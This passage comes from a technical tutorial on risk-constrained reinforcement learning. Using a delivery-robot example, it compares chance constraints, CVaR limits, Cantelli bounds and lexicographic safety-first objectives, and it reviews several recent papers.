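| Short route twice | 0.0004 | 20 |
| Short route, then long route only after a collision | 0.00002 | 19.92 |
| Long route twice | 0.002 | 12 |

Watching the budget makes the robot twenty times less likely to break the limit, for a loss of 0.08 in reward.

The budget also has to be in the state because, as Lu and Yi note, the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is generally not convex. Averaging two permitted policies can therefore give a forbidden one. Suppose that the robot in the two-trip problem ignores its remaining budget, and that its chance of exceeding the budget must be at most 0.0002. It could take the short route on the first trip and, on the second, toss a coin between the short route and standing still. It could also do this in the opposite order. Either plan has a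 0.0002 chance of exceeding the budget. If the two plans are averaged step by step, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.75 on each trip. Its chance of exceeding the budget is then $0.75^2\times 0.0004=0.000225$, which is not allowed.

Tossing one coin at the start to choose between the two plans is allowed, because the probability of exceeding the limit is still 0.0002. But both ways of averaging use each option equally often on each trip, so they have the same occupancy measure and average reward of 15. The occupancy measure therefore does not determine the probability of exceeding the limit, and the linear programme for expected costs cannot express the constraint. If the state includes the budget, the two policies have different occupancy measures and the linear programme can express the constraint.

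But the enlarged problem can be very big. A model with 1,000 states and a budget divided into 100 levels has 100,000 combinations of state and budget level, and with three separate budgets it has a billion. Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and every cost up so that the calculation never understates the risk, but if the grid is too coarse, this greatly overstates the total cost. If the levels are 0.1 apart and each of 100 steps costs 0.01, the rounded total is 10 instead of 1. Lu and Yi assume access to a solver for the resulting planning problem and do not claim that an efficient one exists. Most of their paper concerns the harder case in which the transition probabilities are unknown.

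In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues train neural networks using the running cost total and selective penalties described in the first section, instead of building a table of budgets. This method can handle larger problems, but it no longer gives an exact violation probability for the policy.

A total-cost chance constraint is not sensitive to the size of a violation. With a threshold of $d=1$, a run that costs 1.1 and a run that costs 1,000 each count as one violation. Conditional value at risk, the subject of the next section, takes the size into account.

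### Policies that fail on purpose

When a chance constraint limits the achievable reward, the best policy normally uses the full permitted probability of violation. The delivery robot does so because taking more risk increases its reward, but it gains nothing from the collisions themselves. In other problems, failing itself saves money, so an optimal policy may fail deliberately.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a single decision between two actions. The first costs nothing and always ends in the unsafe state. The second costs 1 and ends safely half the time. The constraint requires a safe outcome with probability at least 0.25. The optimal policy picks each action with probability 0.5, so on half of all runs it takes the action that is certain to fail. This policy meets the constraint exactly, at an average cost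 of 0.5, which is half the cost of always choosing the second action.

Their larger example also involves a delivery robot, which must reach a target among obstacles with probability 0.6 while using as little battery as possible. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes "gives up" by staying near the start, which uses almost no battery but counts as a failure. On the other runs, it follows a long, cautious route. In the paper's opening illustration, successful runs used 21.8 units of battery on average, compared with 19.7 under a revised objective.

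The revised objective counts only the cost of safe runs. Leaving out the cost of failed runs and changing nothing else would make the problem worse, because a robot on an expensive run could then save money by crashing. Schmid and colleagues therefore give each completed run a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which the optimisation chooses along with the policy:

$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\text{cost}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{run is safe})]\ge 1-\delta.$$

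A failed run does not help to satisfy the constraint, so its best weight is zero, however low its cost. A high-cost safe run may also have a weight of zero, so the robot cannot lower the objective further by making that run fail. The objective is therefore the cost of the lowest-cost safe runs whose total probability equals the required probability. The safe runs left out make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of all runs. The weight depends on a run's final cost, so the state has to include the cost so far, and the problem again becomes a CMDP.

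The researchers tested both objectives on a simulated vehicle that had 15 steps to reach a target, with random disturbances to its position and steering. The cost was the total speed it commanded, and the required probability of success was 0.6. Each average comes from 1,000 simulated runs.

| Environment | Successful runs, standard → revised | Failed runs, standard → revised | All runs, standard → revised |
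|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 → 16.23 | 0.96 → 6.85 | 9.84 → 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 → 14.31 | 0.68 → 6.75 | 9.46 → 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 → 12.63 | 0.72 → 6.83 | 8.47 → 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 → 7.04 | 0.73 → 4.10 | 5.85 → 5.93 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs cost less than 1 because the vehicle had hardly moved. Under the revised objective, the vehicle failed while attempting risky shortcuts, and successful runs cost 1% to 24% less. Accepting more risk under the standard objective did not improve the successful runs; it only made the vehicle stay put on more runs.

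These figures come from dynamic programming on a grid. When the researchers trained neural networks on the revised objective, successful runs had a higher cost than under the standard policy in three of the four environments, by between 0.07 and 1.15. In the environment with the slit, the trained policy never learned to use it. The revised objective may therefore help little if the training method cannot find a good policy.

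### When to leave out the cost of failed runs

The revised objective no longer rewards failing, but it doesn't reward extra safety either. In the two-action example, it scores the coin toss and the always-costly action equally, although one is safe 25% of the time and the other 50%. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. As stated, this step appears not to separate the two policies in their own example, because it also counts only the weighted runs and both policies score 0.25. They found no measurable ties in problems with more steps.

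A simpler remedy for that example is to keep the standard objective and the constraint, and add a cost $F$ for failing. The free action then costs $F$ and the costly action costs $1+F/2$ on average, so the costly action is the best choice every time if $F$ is above 2. This brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a penalty, but the constraint still enforces the limit if $F$ is too low.

Whether failed runs should count depends on what their cost represents. An airline gains nothing from the fuel saved when a plane crashes, and Schmid and colleagues are right that this saving should not make a flight plan look cheaper. But when a building is allowed to reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a few summer days, the saving in electricity is real and the discomfort passes. The owner may want that trade, and optimizing the standard objective finds it. Battery charge used on failed deliveries is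 also a real expense, and in the simulations the average cost over all runs rose by 20% or more in three of the four environments.

A more serious problem is that the delivery experiments count a run as unsafe both when the vehicle enters a forbidden area and when it merely fails to arrive in time. The constraint allowed up to 40% of runs to be unsafe. Under the standard policy, most of that 40% was taken up by vehicles that stayed near the start, where they were unlikely to hit anything. The revised policy used it for attempts to pass close to obstacles, so it probably caused more collisions while satisfying the same constraint. An owner who minds a collision more than a late parcel should set separate limits for the two, so that a reduction in missed deliveries does not allow more collisions.

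## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. A CVaR constraint requires $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le d$, where $Z$ is the total cost of a run and the designer chooses both $\alpha$ and the limit $d$. Unlike a chance constraint, it depends on how far a run's cost exceeds the limit. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the highest cost the policy can incur.

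### A formula for the tail average

The value at risk is the smallest cost level that a run exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{v:\Pr(Z>v)\le\alpha\}.$$

If costs vary continuously, exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of runs cost more than $v=\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$, and CVaR is the average cost of those runs. It equals $v$ plus their average excess over $v$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-v)^+\big].$$

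Here $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The expectation averages the excess over all runs, and dividing by $\alpha$ converts this to an average over only the fraction $\alpha$ of runs that produced the excess.

This expression is awkward to optimise, because $v$ changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique for financial portfolios that finds VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. It replaces $v$ with a free number $\nu$ and minimises over it:

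$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Raising $\nu$ by a small amount $h$ increases the first term by $h$. It also reduces the excess by $h$ on every run that costs more than $\nu$, so the second term falls by $h\Pr(Z>\nu)/\alpha$. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs cost more than $\nu$, and rises once fewer do. Its minimum is at the VaR, where it equals CVaR.

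The formula also covers discrete costs, like those of the delivery robot. On the long route with $\alpha=0.01$, the VaR is 0, because only 0.1% of runs cost anything. The worst 1% of runs includes every collision, but collisions make up only a tenth of it and the other runs cost nothing, so the average is $0.1\times10=1$. Averaging only the runs that cost more than the VaR would give 10, and averaging those that cost at least the VaR would give 0.01, since that includes every run. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the correct treatment as splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR.

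Any policy that satisfies a CVaR limit also satisfies the chance constraint with $\delta=\alpha$ and the same $d$. The proof takes two lines:

$$d\;\ge\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z))^+\big]\;\ge\;\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z),$$
$$\text{so}\quad\Pr(Z>d)\le\Pr\big(Z>\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big)\le\alpha.$$

Notation is a common source of mistakes. Some papers use $\alpha$ for the fraction of runs left out of the average, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ is $\alpha = 0.05$ here. Others use rewards instead of costs and average the lowest rewards.

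### The delivery robot at different tail fractions

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR, long route | CVaR, short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 |

The long route looks safer when $\alpha$ is above 0.01, and the short route looks safer when it is below. When $\alpha$ is large, the tail average includes collision-free runs, which reduce the effect of the rare severe collisions. At $\alpha=0.001$, the tail of the long route contains only collisions of cost 10, whereas a collision on the short route has a cost of at most 1. The long route looks safer at every tolerance under a limit on the probability of a collision, because that probability doesn't depend on severity. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects both how cautious the limit is and which route looks safer.

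A CVaR limit can also forbid a mixture of two options that it permits separately. At $\alpha=0.01$ both routes have a CVaR of 1. If the robot tosses a coin between them, the worst 1% of runs consists of the severe collisions from the long route and some mild ones from the short route, and the average rises to 1.45. This can happen because CVaR is concave in the probability distribution, so the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the separate CVaRs, as Shapiro and Li (2026) explain in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. An expected-cost budget or a chance constraint always permits an initial coin toss between two policies that it permits separately.

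The CVaR of a sum of costs never exceeds the sum of their CVaRs, which is one of the conditions for a *coherent* risk measure. VaR fails this condition. At $\alpha=0.03$, one trip by the short route has a VaR of 0, because the robot collides on only 2% of trips. Two independent trips have a VaR of 1, because the probability of at least one collision is 3.96%. If a designer limits the CVaR of each trip to $d/2$, the CVaR of their total cost is guaranteed to be at most $d$, but the same guarantee does not hold for VaR.

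CVaR's sensitivity to severity is a drawback when nobody knows how bad the worst accident could be. Suppose the long route also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs 100,000. Its CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ rises from 0.2 to about 2.2, while its VaR remains 0. Ten thousand trial runs would almost certainly not include such an accident. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change of this kind can move CVaR by any amount. They cite this as a reason to study other measures, though they acknowledge that some authors consider it an advantage. For safety it probably is an advantage, as long as the designer can bound the possible harm. Without a bound, the CVaR computed from data may be far from the true value.

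### Applying CVaR to the whole run

The most direct choice is the CVaR of a run's total cost, often called *static* CVaR. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, introduced reinforcement learning algorithms for MDPs with this constraint. They used the fact that a minimum over $\nu$ is at most $d$ exactly when some value of $\nu$ gives at most $d$. The designer can therefore choose $\nu$ together with the policy:

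$$\max_{\pi,\,\nu}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\le d.$$

If $\nu$ is fixed, the constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[(Z-\nu)^+]\le\alpha(d-\nu)$. This is an ordinary expected-cost budget that counts only the part of each run's cost above $\nu$. The agent needs to know how much the run has cost so far, so the state must include a running total, as it did for a chance constraint on total cost. For a small, known model, one could solve this CMDP for many values of $\nu$ and keep the best result. Chow and colleagues instead adjust $\nu$, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together using sampled runs, and prove convergence to a locally optimal policy.

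The penalty comes only when the run ends, which makes it hard to tell which earlier actions caused it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reformulates the enlarged problem to address this. The usual training method for maximising the CVaR of a run's return also wastes data, because it learns only from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. At $\alpha=0.05$ it discards 95% of them, including the most successful.

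Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but lower any return above a cap to the cap. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy. Nobody knows that value in advance, so their algorithm estimates it during training. In one test, a betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises the average result, at about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing about 74% of the time. Maximising CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ requires betting far less.

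*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all tail fractions from 0 to $\alpha$. VaR has a step-by-step learning rule that uses every run, so the method trains on a weighted sum of CVaR and the equivalent average of VaRs. Like the method of Mead and colleagues, it maximises CVaR itself rather than maximising a separate reward subject to a limit on CVaR.

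When the reward is separate from the cost, a CVaR limit can produce an agent that does nothing even when the limit allows it to do something useful. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested an existing method in a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path usually had a low cost but occasionally a very high one, and the long path had a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost was rare enough, the agent took neither path. It was overly conservative in the sense defined earlier, since the long path was feasible. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the agent overestimated the long path's cost and so explored too cautiously. Their own method explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and it found the long path.

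### Applying CVaR to single steps

CVaR can instead describe the distribution of per-step costs, pooled across all the agent's steps. Suppose every run has 100 steps. One policy incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, and another incurs a cost of 10 at one step and nothing at the rest. Both have a total cost of 10 on every run, so their static CVaRs are equal. At $\alpha=0.01$, however, the per-step CVaR is 0.1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. The per-step version suits sudden harms, such as an impact or a spike in current, but would miss slow accumulation, such as a radiation dose.

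Limiting the CVaR of per-step costs is also easier computationally. For a fixed $\nu$, the designer replaces each step's cost $c(s,a)$ with $\nu+(c(s,a)-\nu)^+/\alpha$ and solves an ordinary CMDP, without tracking a running total. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use this structure to wrap their method around standard training algorithms. They prove that replacing the constraints with penalties leaves the optimal value unchanged under certain conditions, including that, for $\nu$ near its best value, some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. They object that no comparable result connects Chow and colleagues' penalised problem to the original one, although Chow and colleagues claim a local version. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies CVaR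 to per-step costs in systems that run indefinitely, where a total cost may not be meaningful.

### When a good plan looks wrong later

A plan that is optimal under static CVaR at the start of a run may no longer be optimal halfway through. Suppose a delivery request arrives on one day in ten, and the robot must then take one of its two routes. Its owner judges each day's cost by CVaR with $\alpha=0.005$.

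In the morning, before anyone knows whether a request will arrive, the long route has an expected cost of 0.001 and a CVaR of $0.001/0.005=0.2$. The short route has a CVaR of 0.4, so the owner plans to use the long one. After a request arrives, the CVaR recalculated with the same $\alpha$ is 2 for the long route and 1 for the short route, so the owner now prefers the short one. If the limit were 0.3, only the long route would be permitted in the morning, and neither route would be permitted after the request.

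This is *time inconsistency*. The worst 0.5% of days all fall among the 10% with a request, so they make up 5% of those days. Keeping to the morning's plan therefore means using $\alpha=0.05$ once a request arrives, which again gives 0.2 for the long route and 0.4 for the short one. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call this *precommitted* CVaR, because every later choice follows from the risk preference set at the start.

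*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) reports that critics treat such reversals as a sign of irrational behaviour. This objection is weaker for a robot that only executes a stored policy, since the robot will not reconsider. It matters more if the system replans or if a person has to approve each action at the time. Shapiro and Li also point out that consistency depends on the risk measures used at later stages. Given a policy that no other policy uniformly improves on, they construct later measures under which it remains optimal.

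The usual consistent alternative is *nested* CVaR, which works backwards from the end of the run:

$$\rho_t(s_t)=\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s_t,a_t)+\rho_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Nested CVaR becomes more cautious with each step because it takes the tail average of a quantity that is already a tail average. Suppose a loss of 10 occurs only if two independent mishaps, each with probability 0.05, happen in sequence. The loss has probability 0.0025, and its static CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is 0.5, but its nested CVaR is 10, the same as if the loss were certain. In an example by Gagne and Dayan with $\alpha=0.1$, an agent that uses nested CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 because the alternative has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 5.

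Gagne and Dayan also compared the approaches on a simulated grid. The agent receives 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom. Slips are twice as likely when it moves right. At $\alpha=0.18$, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, including squares next to the drop where it would have quit if it had started there. An agent that resets $\alpha$ to 0.18 at each square sets off to the right, but turns back after slipping. The nested agent quits at once. Mead and colleagues add that nested CVaR is hard to interpret, so an owner would find it difficult to choose $\alpha$.

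No choice of one-step measures avoids the conflict entirely. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, only the average and the maximum exactly equal a chain of one-step measures of the same kind. These are the two extremes of CVaR. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the static and nested versions both become a limit on the worst possible cost, and the time inconsistency disappears.

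### A limit based on the mean and variance

Both VaR and CVaR depend on rare runs, which makes them hard to estimate at small tolerances. The mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost draw on every run. *Cantelli's inequality* turns them into a bound on the probability of a high cost, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\Pr(Z-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}\qquad\text{for any }\lambda>0.$$

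To enforce a chance constraint, set $\lambda=d-\mu$ and require the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$. Rearranging gives the *Cantelli constraint*:

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\le d.$$

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, train policies under this constraint. They write it in squared form, $(1/\delta-1)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2$, and require separately that $\mu\le d$, since the squared inequality alone would also accept a policy whose average cost was far above the limit. The variance does not look like a sum of step costs, but a running total makes it one. If $y_t$ is the undiscounted cost before step $t$, then

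$$Z^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big),$$

so an algorithm can estimate the average of $Z^2$ step by step and subtract $\mu^2$.

Covering every possible distribution requires a wide safety margin. At $\delta=0.01$ the average cost must be about 10 standard deviations below the limit, compared with 2.3 if the cost followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At $\delta=0.0001$ the margins are about 100 and 3.7 standard deviations. Assuming a Gaussian to narrow the margin is risky. In two of Tangri and Calliess's simulated tasks, it would have understated the violation rate by factors of tens of thousands to millions.

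As $\delta$ approaches zero, the Cantelli margin grows without bound even when the cost has a maximum. On the short route at $\delta=0.0001$, the left-hand side of the constraint is about 14, although no run costs more than 1. For a fixed limit, only policies whose cost hardly varies can satisfy the constraint at very small tolerances. The Cantelli constraint does not take the maximum cost into account, so a designer who knows it should first check it against the limit.

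### What the safe approximations cost

At the same limit and tolerance, every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit. Suppose that the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs costs $\mu+a$ on average. The other runs must then average $\mu-a\delta/(1-\delta)$ to bring the overall mean back to $\mu$. The difference between the two groups alone contributes $a^2\delta/(1-\delta)$ to the variance, so $\sigma^2$ is at least that large. Solving for $a$ gives

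$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(Z)=\mu+a\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

The Cantelli constraint caps the right-hand side at $d$, so it also caps CVaR, and a cap on CVaR implies the chance constraint. The sets of permitted policies are therefore nested, with Cantelli inside CVaR and CVaR inside the chance constraint.

The robot example shows how much each step can reduce the reward. The limit is $d=0.5$, so any collision exceeds it, and the tolerance is 0.01.

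| Constraint | Best policy | Average reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Short route on 47% of runs, long route on the rest | 7.9 | 0.01 |
| CVaR limit | Long route half the time, otherwise stand still | 3 | 0.0005 |
| Cantelli constraint | Short route on one run in eight, otherwise stand still | 1.25 | 0.0025 |

The CVaR limit is below the cost of even the mildest collision, so to meet it, the worst 1% of runs must include some without a collision. CVaR then equals the expected cost divided by $\alpha$, and the limit amounts to an expected-cost budget of $0.01\times0.5=0.005$. The robot uses the long route for its few deliveries because that route earns more reward per unit of expected cost. Under the Cantelli constraint, it switches to the short route because variance depends on the square of the cost, so a collision of cost 10 counts a hundred times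 as much as one of cost 1.

The first drop in reward, from 7.9 to 3, brings no benefit if the owner cares only about the probability of exceeding the limit. If the owner also cares about severity, the policy that satisfies the chance constraint is too dangerous, because the average cost of its worst 1% of runs is about 1.47, nearly three times the limit. The further drop to 1.25 is harder to justify on safety grounds. It results from using a constraint that is easier to estimate, which matters little for a robot with known collision rates but may matter a good deal when the designer has to infer the tail from a limited number of runs.

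## Putting safety strictly before reward

An expected-cost budget, a chance constraint and a CVaR limit all require the designer to name a number that the policy must not exceed. A lexicographic objective needs no such number. It compares two policies on safety first and looks at reward only if they are equally safe, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. If $p(\pi)$ is the probability that a run under policy $\pi$ includes a violation, then $\pi$ ranks above $\pi'$ when

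$$p(\pi)<p(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad p(\pi)=p(\pi')\ \text{and}\ J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

The designer can put expected cost in place of $p$, and can add further objectives below reward.

If safety comes strictly before reward, the delivery robot stands still, because that has a collision probability of 0, compared with 0.001 for the long route and 0.02 for the short one. It would stand still even if the short route earned a million instead of 10. If the owner requires a delivery on every run, no policy can meet a collision limit below 0.001, but the lexicographic ordering still selects the long route. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this ordering for designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but do not know what level of safety the environment allows.

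The drawback of a ranking is that it always selects a policy, even when the safest one is too dangerous. If the two routes had collision probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the robot would take the first, whereas no policy would satisfy a chance constraint with a 1% limit. Something similar happened when Skalse and colleagues trained agents to drive through an intersection in dense traffic. Every algorithm they tested had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. For a real car, it would be better to stop training and report the problem.

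### The axiom that strict priority gives up

Expected utility theory starts from preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person who satisfies four axioms ranks lotteries by the average of a single number, utility:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
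- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Strict priority for safety violates only one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Continuity. Suppose a safe delivery is better than standing still, which is better than a collision. Continuity requires some gamble between a delivery and a collision to be exactly as good as standing still. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because any chance of a collision makes the gamble worse than standing still, and with no chance of one it is better. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without Continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers compared from first to last, though his theorem does not determine the list's length.

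*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds a "Safety First" axiom that fixes the length of the utility vector at two. Under this axiom, a lottery with any positive probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. A safe outcome $o$ then has utility $(0,u'(o))$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1,0)$. The expected utility is $(0,0)$ for standing still, $(-0.001,\,5.994)$ for the long route and $(-0.02,\,9.8)$ for the short one. The first number is minus the collision probability, and the second is the average reward when runs with a collision count as zero.

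For decisions over time, they also assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future. If the rest of a run is safe with probability $q$ and has a second component of $v$, then a safe event with reward $r$ before it gives the utility

$$(q-1,\; q\,r+\gamma v).$$

The objective weights the reward by the probability that the run stays safe. An unsafe event fixes the utility at $(-1,0)$ regardless of what follows, so the objective treats a scratch and a fatal collision the same if the designer labels both unsafe. A utility vector with more components could prioritize avoiding fatal collisions over avoiding scratches.

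A CMDP violates Independence. Under a collision limit of 0.01, the robot's long route is permitted and its short route is not, so the long route is better. If the robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to take a given route or stand still, both mixtures are permitted, and the short-route mixture is better because it earns 5 instead of 3. Such reversals mean that the best policy under a budget may need to randomise and can depend on the mix of starting states. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, which keeps Independence, has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Under strict priority, the robot's best choice at an open door therefore doesn't depend on how often the door is locked.

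Their proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every component, but their recursion for the probability of safety uses a factor of exactly 1. For tasks of fixed length, working backwards from the last step gives the same conclusion, as long as the policy is allowed to depend on the time remaining.

### A finite penalty that makes the same choice

No single number can represent the lexicographic order over all possible lotteries, but one can reproduce its choice in a given problem. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that look only at the current state. Let $p^*$ be the lowest violation probability among them and $J^*$ the highest reward available at that probability. Deducting $w$ per unit of violation probability leads to the same choice whenever

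$$w>\max_{\pi:\,p(\pi)>p^*}\frac{J(\pi)-J^*}{p(\pi)-p^*}.$$

Each fraction is the reward gained per unit of extra risk. It is $6/0.001=6{,}000$ for the robot's long route and $10/0.02=500$ for the short one. Any weight above 6,000 therefore keeps the robot still, as the collision penalty did in the first section.

As with that penalty, the designer cannot choose the weight without knowing the rewards and probabilities. If the long route's collision probability were 0.00001, the threshold would be 600,000. The lower a route's collision probability, the larger the weight needed to rule it out, and no weight is large enough for every problem. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, but they argue for a two-part reward because the designer can specify it before knowing the environment.

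Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Unlike the penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, theirs does not require an action that is certain to be safe. It depends on three quantities: the range of rewards per step, $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$; the *diameter* $D$, the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish from any state; and the *controllability* $C$. To find $C$, one takes each pair of policies, finds the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and then takes the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Switching to the safest policy can lose at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in reward, and from some state it improves the probability of safety by at least $C$. A penalty larger than

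$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\frac{D}{C}$$

therefore guarantees that the optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending.

The paper presents this as an exact threshold, below which the optimal policy is unsafe, but the robot is a counterexample. With a reward range of 10, a diameter of 1 and a controllability of 0.001, the formula gives 10,000, although about 6,000 is enough to make the optimal policy safe.

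Computing $D$ and $C$ requires knowing how every policy behaves from every state. The paper's learning algorithm avoids this by setting $C$ to 1, which is correct for deterministic environments, and using the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far as the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidents to push the penalty up in random environments, but this may not be enough when accidents are rare. With a small learning rate, the delivery robot's estimates would stay between 0 and 10, so the penalty would stay near 10 and the robot would keep taking the short route. Setting an enormous penalty from the start can slow training, as larger penalties did in a small grid world with lava.

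### Paying any price for a little more safety

In the example, standing still carries no risk, but a real parked robot could be hit by a van. Suppose standing still has a collision probability of 0.0001, and the owner can pay to have the robot locked in a guarded store. This option has a reward of −100 and a collision probability of 0.00009.

| Option | Reward | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
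| Guarded store | −100 | 0.00009 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Long route | 6 | 0.001 |
| Short route | 10 | 0.02 |

The strict ordering selects the guarded store. Over 100,000 runs, this prevents one collision and gives up 10 million units of reward. The penalty needed to reproduce the ordering's choice rises from 6,000 to 10 million, although the two delivery routes have not changed. A chance constraint with $\delta=0.0001$ would let the robot stand still and earn no reward.

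Under this ordering, the same reduction in risk would also justify a reward of minus a billion. Few owners would agree to that, even those who say safety comes first, since the money could probably prevent more harm elsewhere. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

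### Why reward rarely gets a say

Reward affects the choice between two policies only when their safety is exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues give an example of a small grid where moving left or right from one square carries the same probability of harm, so the agent goes right, where the reward is higher. But an agent that has to estimate these probabilities will almost never find a tie.

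Suppose the robot must deliver by one of two roads. Both have a true collision probability of 0.001, but one earns 6 and the other 60. After 10,000 trial runs on each, the robot has recorded about ten collisions per road. Reward decides the choice only if the two counts are equal, which happens about 9% of the time. Otherwise the robot takes the road with fewer recorded collisions, which is the poorly paid one in about 45% of cases. More data makes ties rarer, and after a million trials on each road the counts match less than 1% of the time. The difference between the estimated probabilities shrinks, but the strict ordering ignores its size. Estimates from a neural network would almost never tie, because its outputs vary continuously.

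Two actions can remain tied if neither carries any risk and the agent estimates risk by counting, because both counts are then zero. But if every movement carries some risk, the safest behaviour is often to avoid moving. Skalse and colleagues tested agents on a large grid with some unsafe squares, where a random push replaced the agent's move on a tenth of steps. Their lexicographic method based on estimated action values was the safest of those compared but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic methods, which adjust the policy directly, earned the most reward and were about as safe as two constrained methods.

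### Thresholds and slack

Researchers have relaxed the ordering because of both problems, the unlimited loss of reward and the lack of ties. With a *threshold*, the designer treats all policies whose violation probability is at most a chosen $\delta$ as equally safe, so the ordering compares $\max(p(\pi),\delta)$ instead of $p(\pi)$. With $\delta=0.01$, the original robot takes the short route on 47% of runs and the long route on the rest, as it did under a chance constraint with the same $\delta$.

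The chance constraint and the thresholded ordering differ only when no policy meets the limit. If the robot must deliver and $\delta=0.0005$, the chance constraint has no solution, while the thresholded ordering selects the long route, whose risk of 0.001 is twice the limit. The thresholded ordering is therefore a chance constraint with a fallback, and the designer still has to check whether the resulting policy meets the limit.

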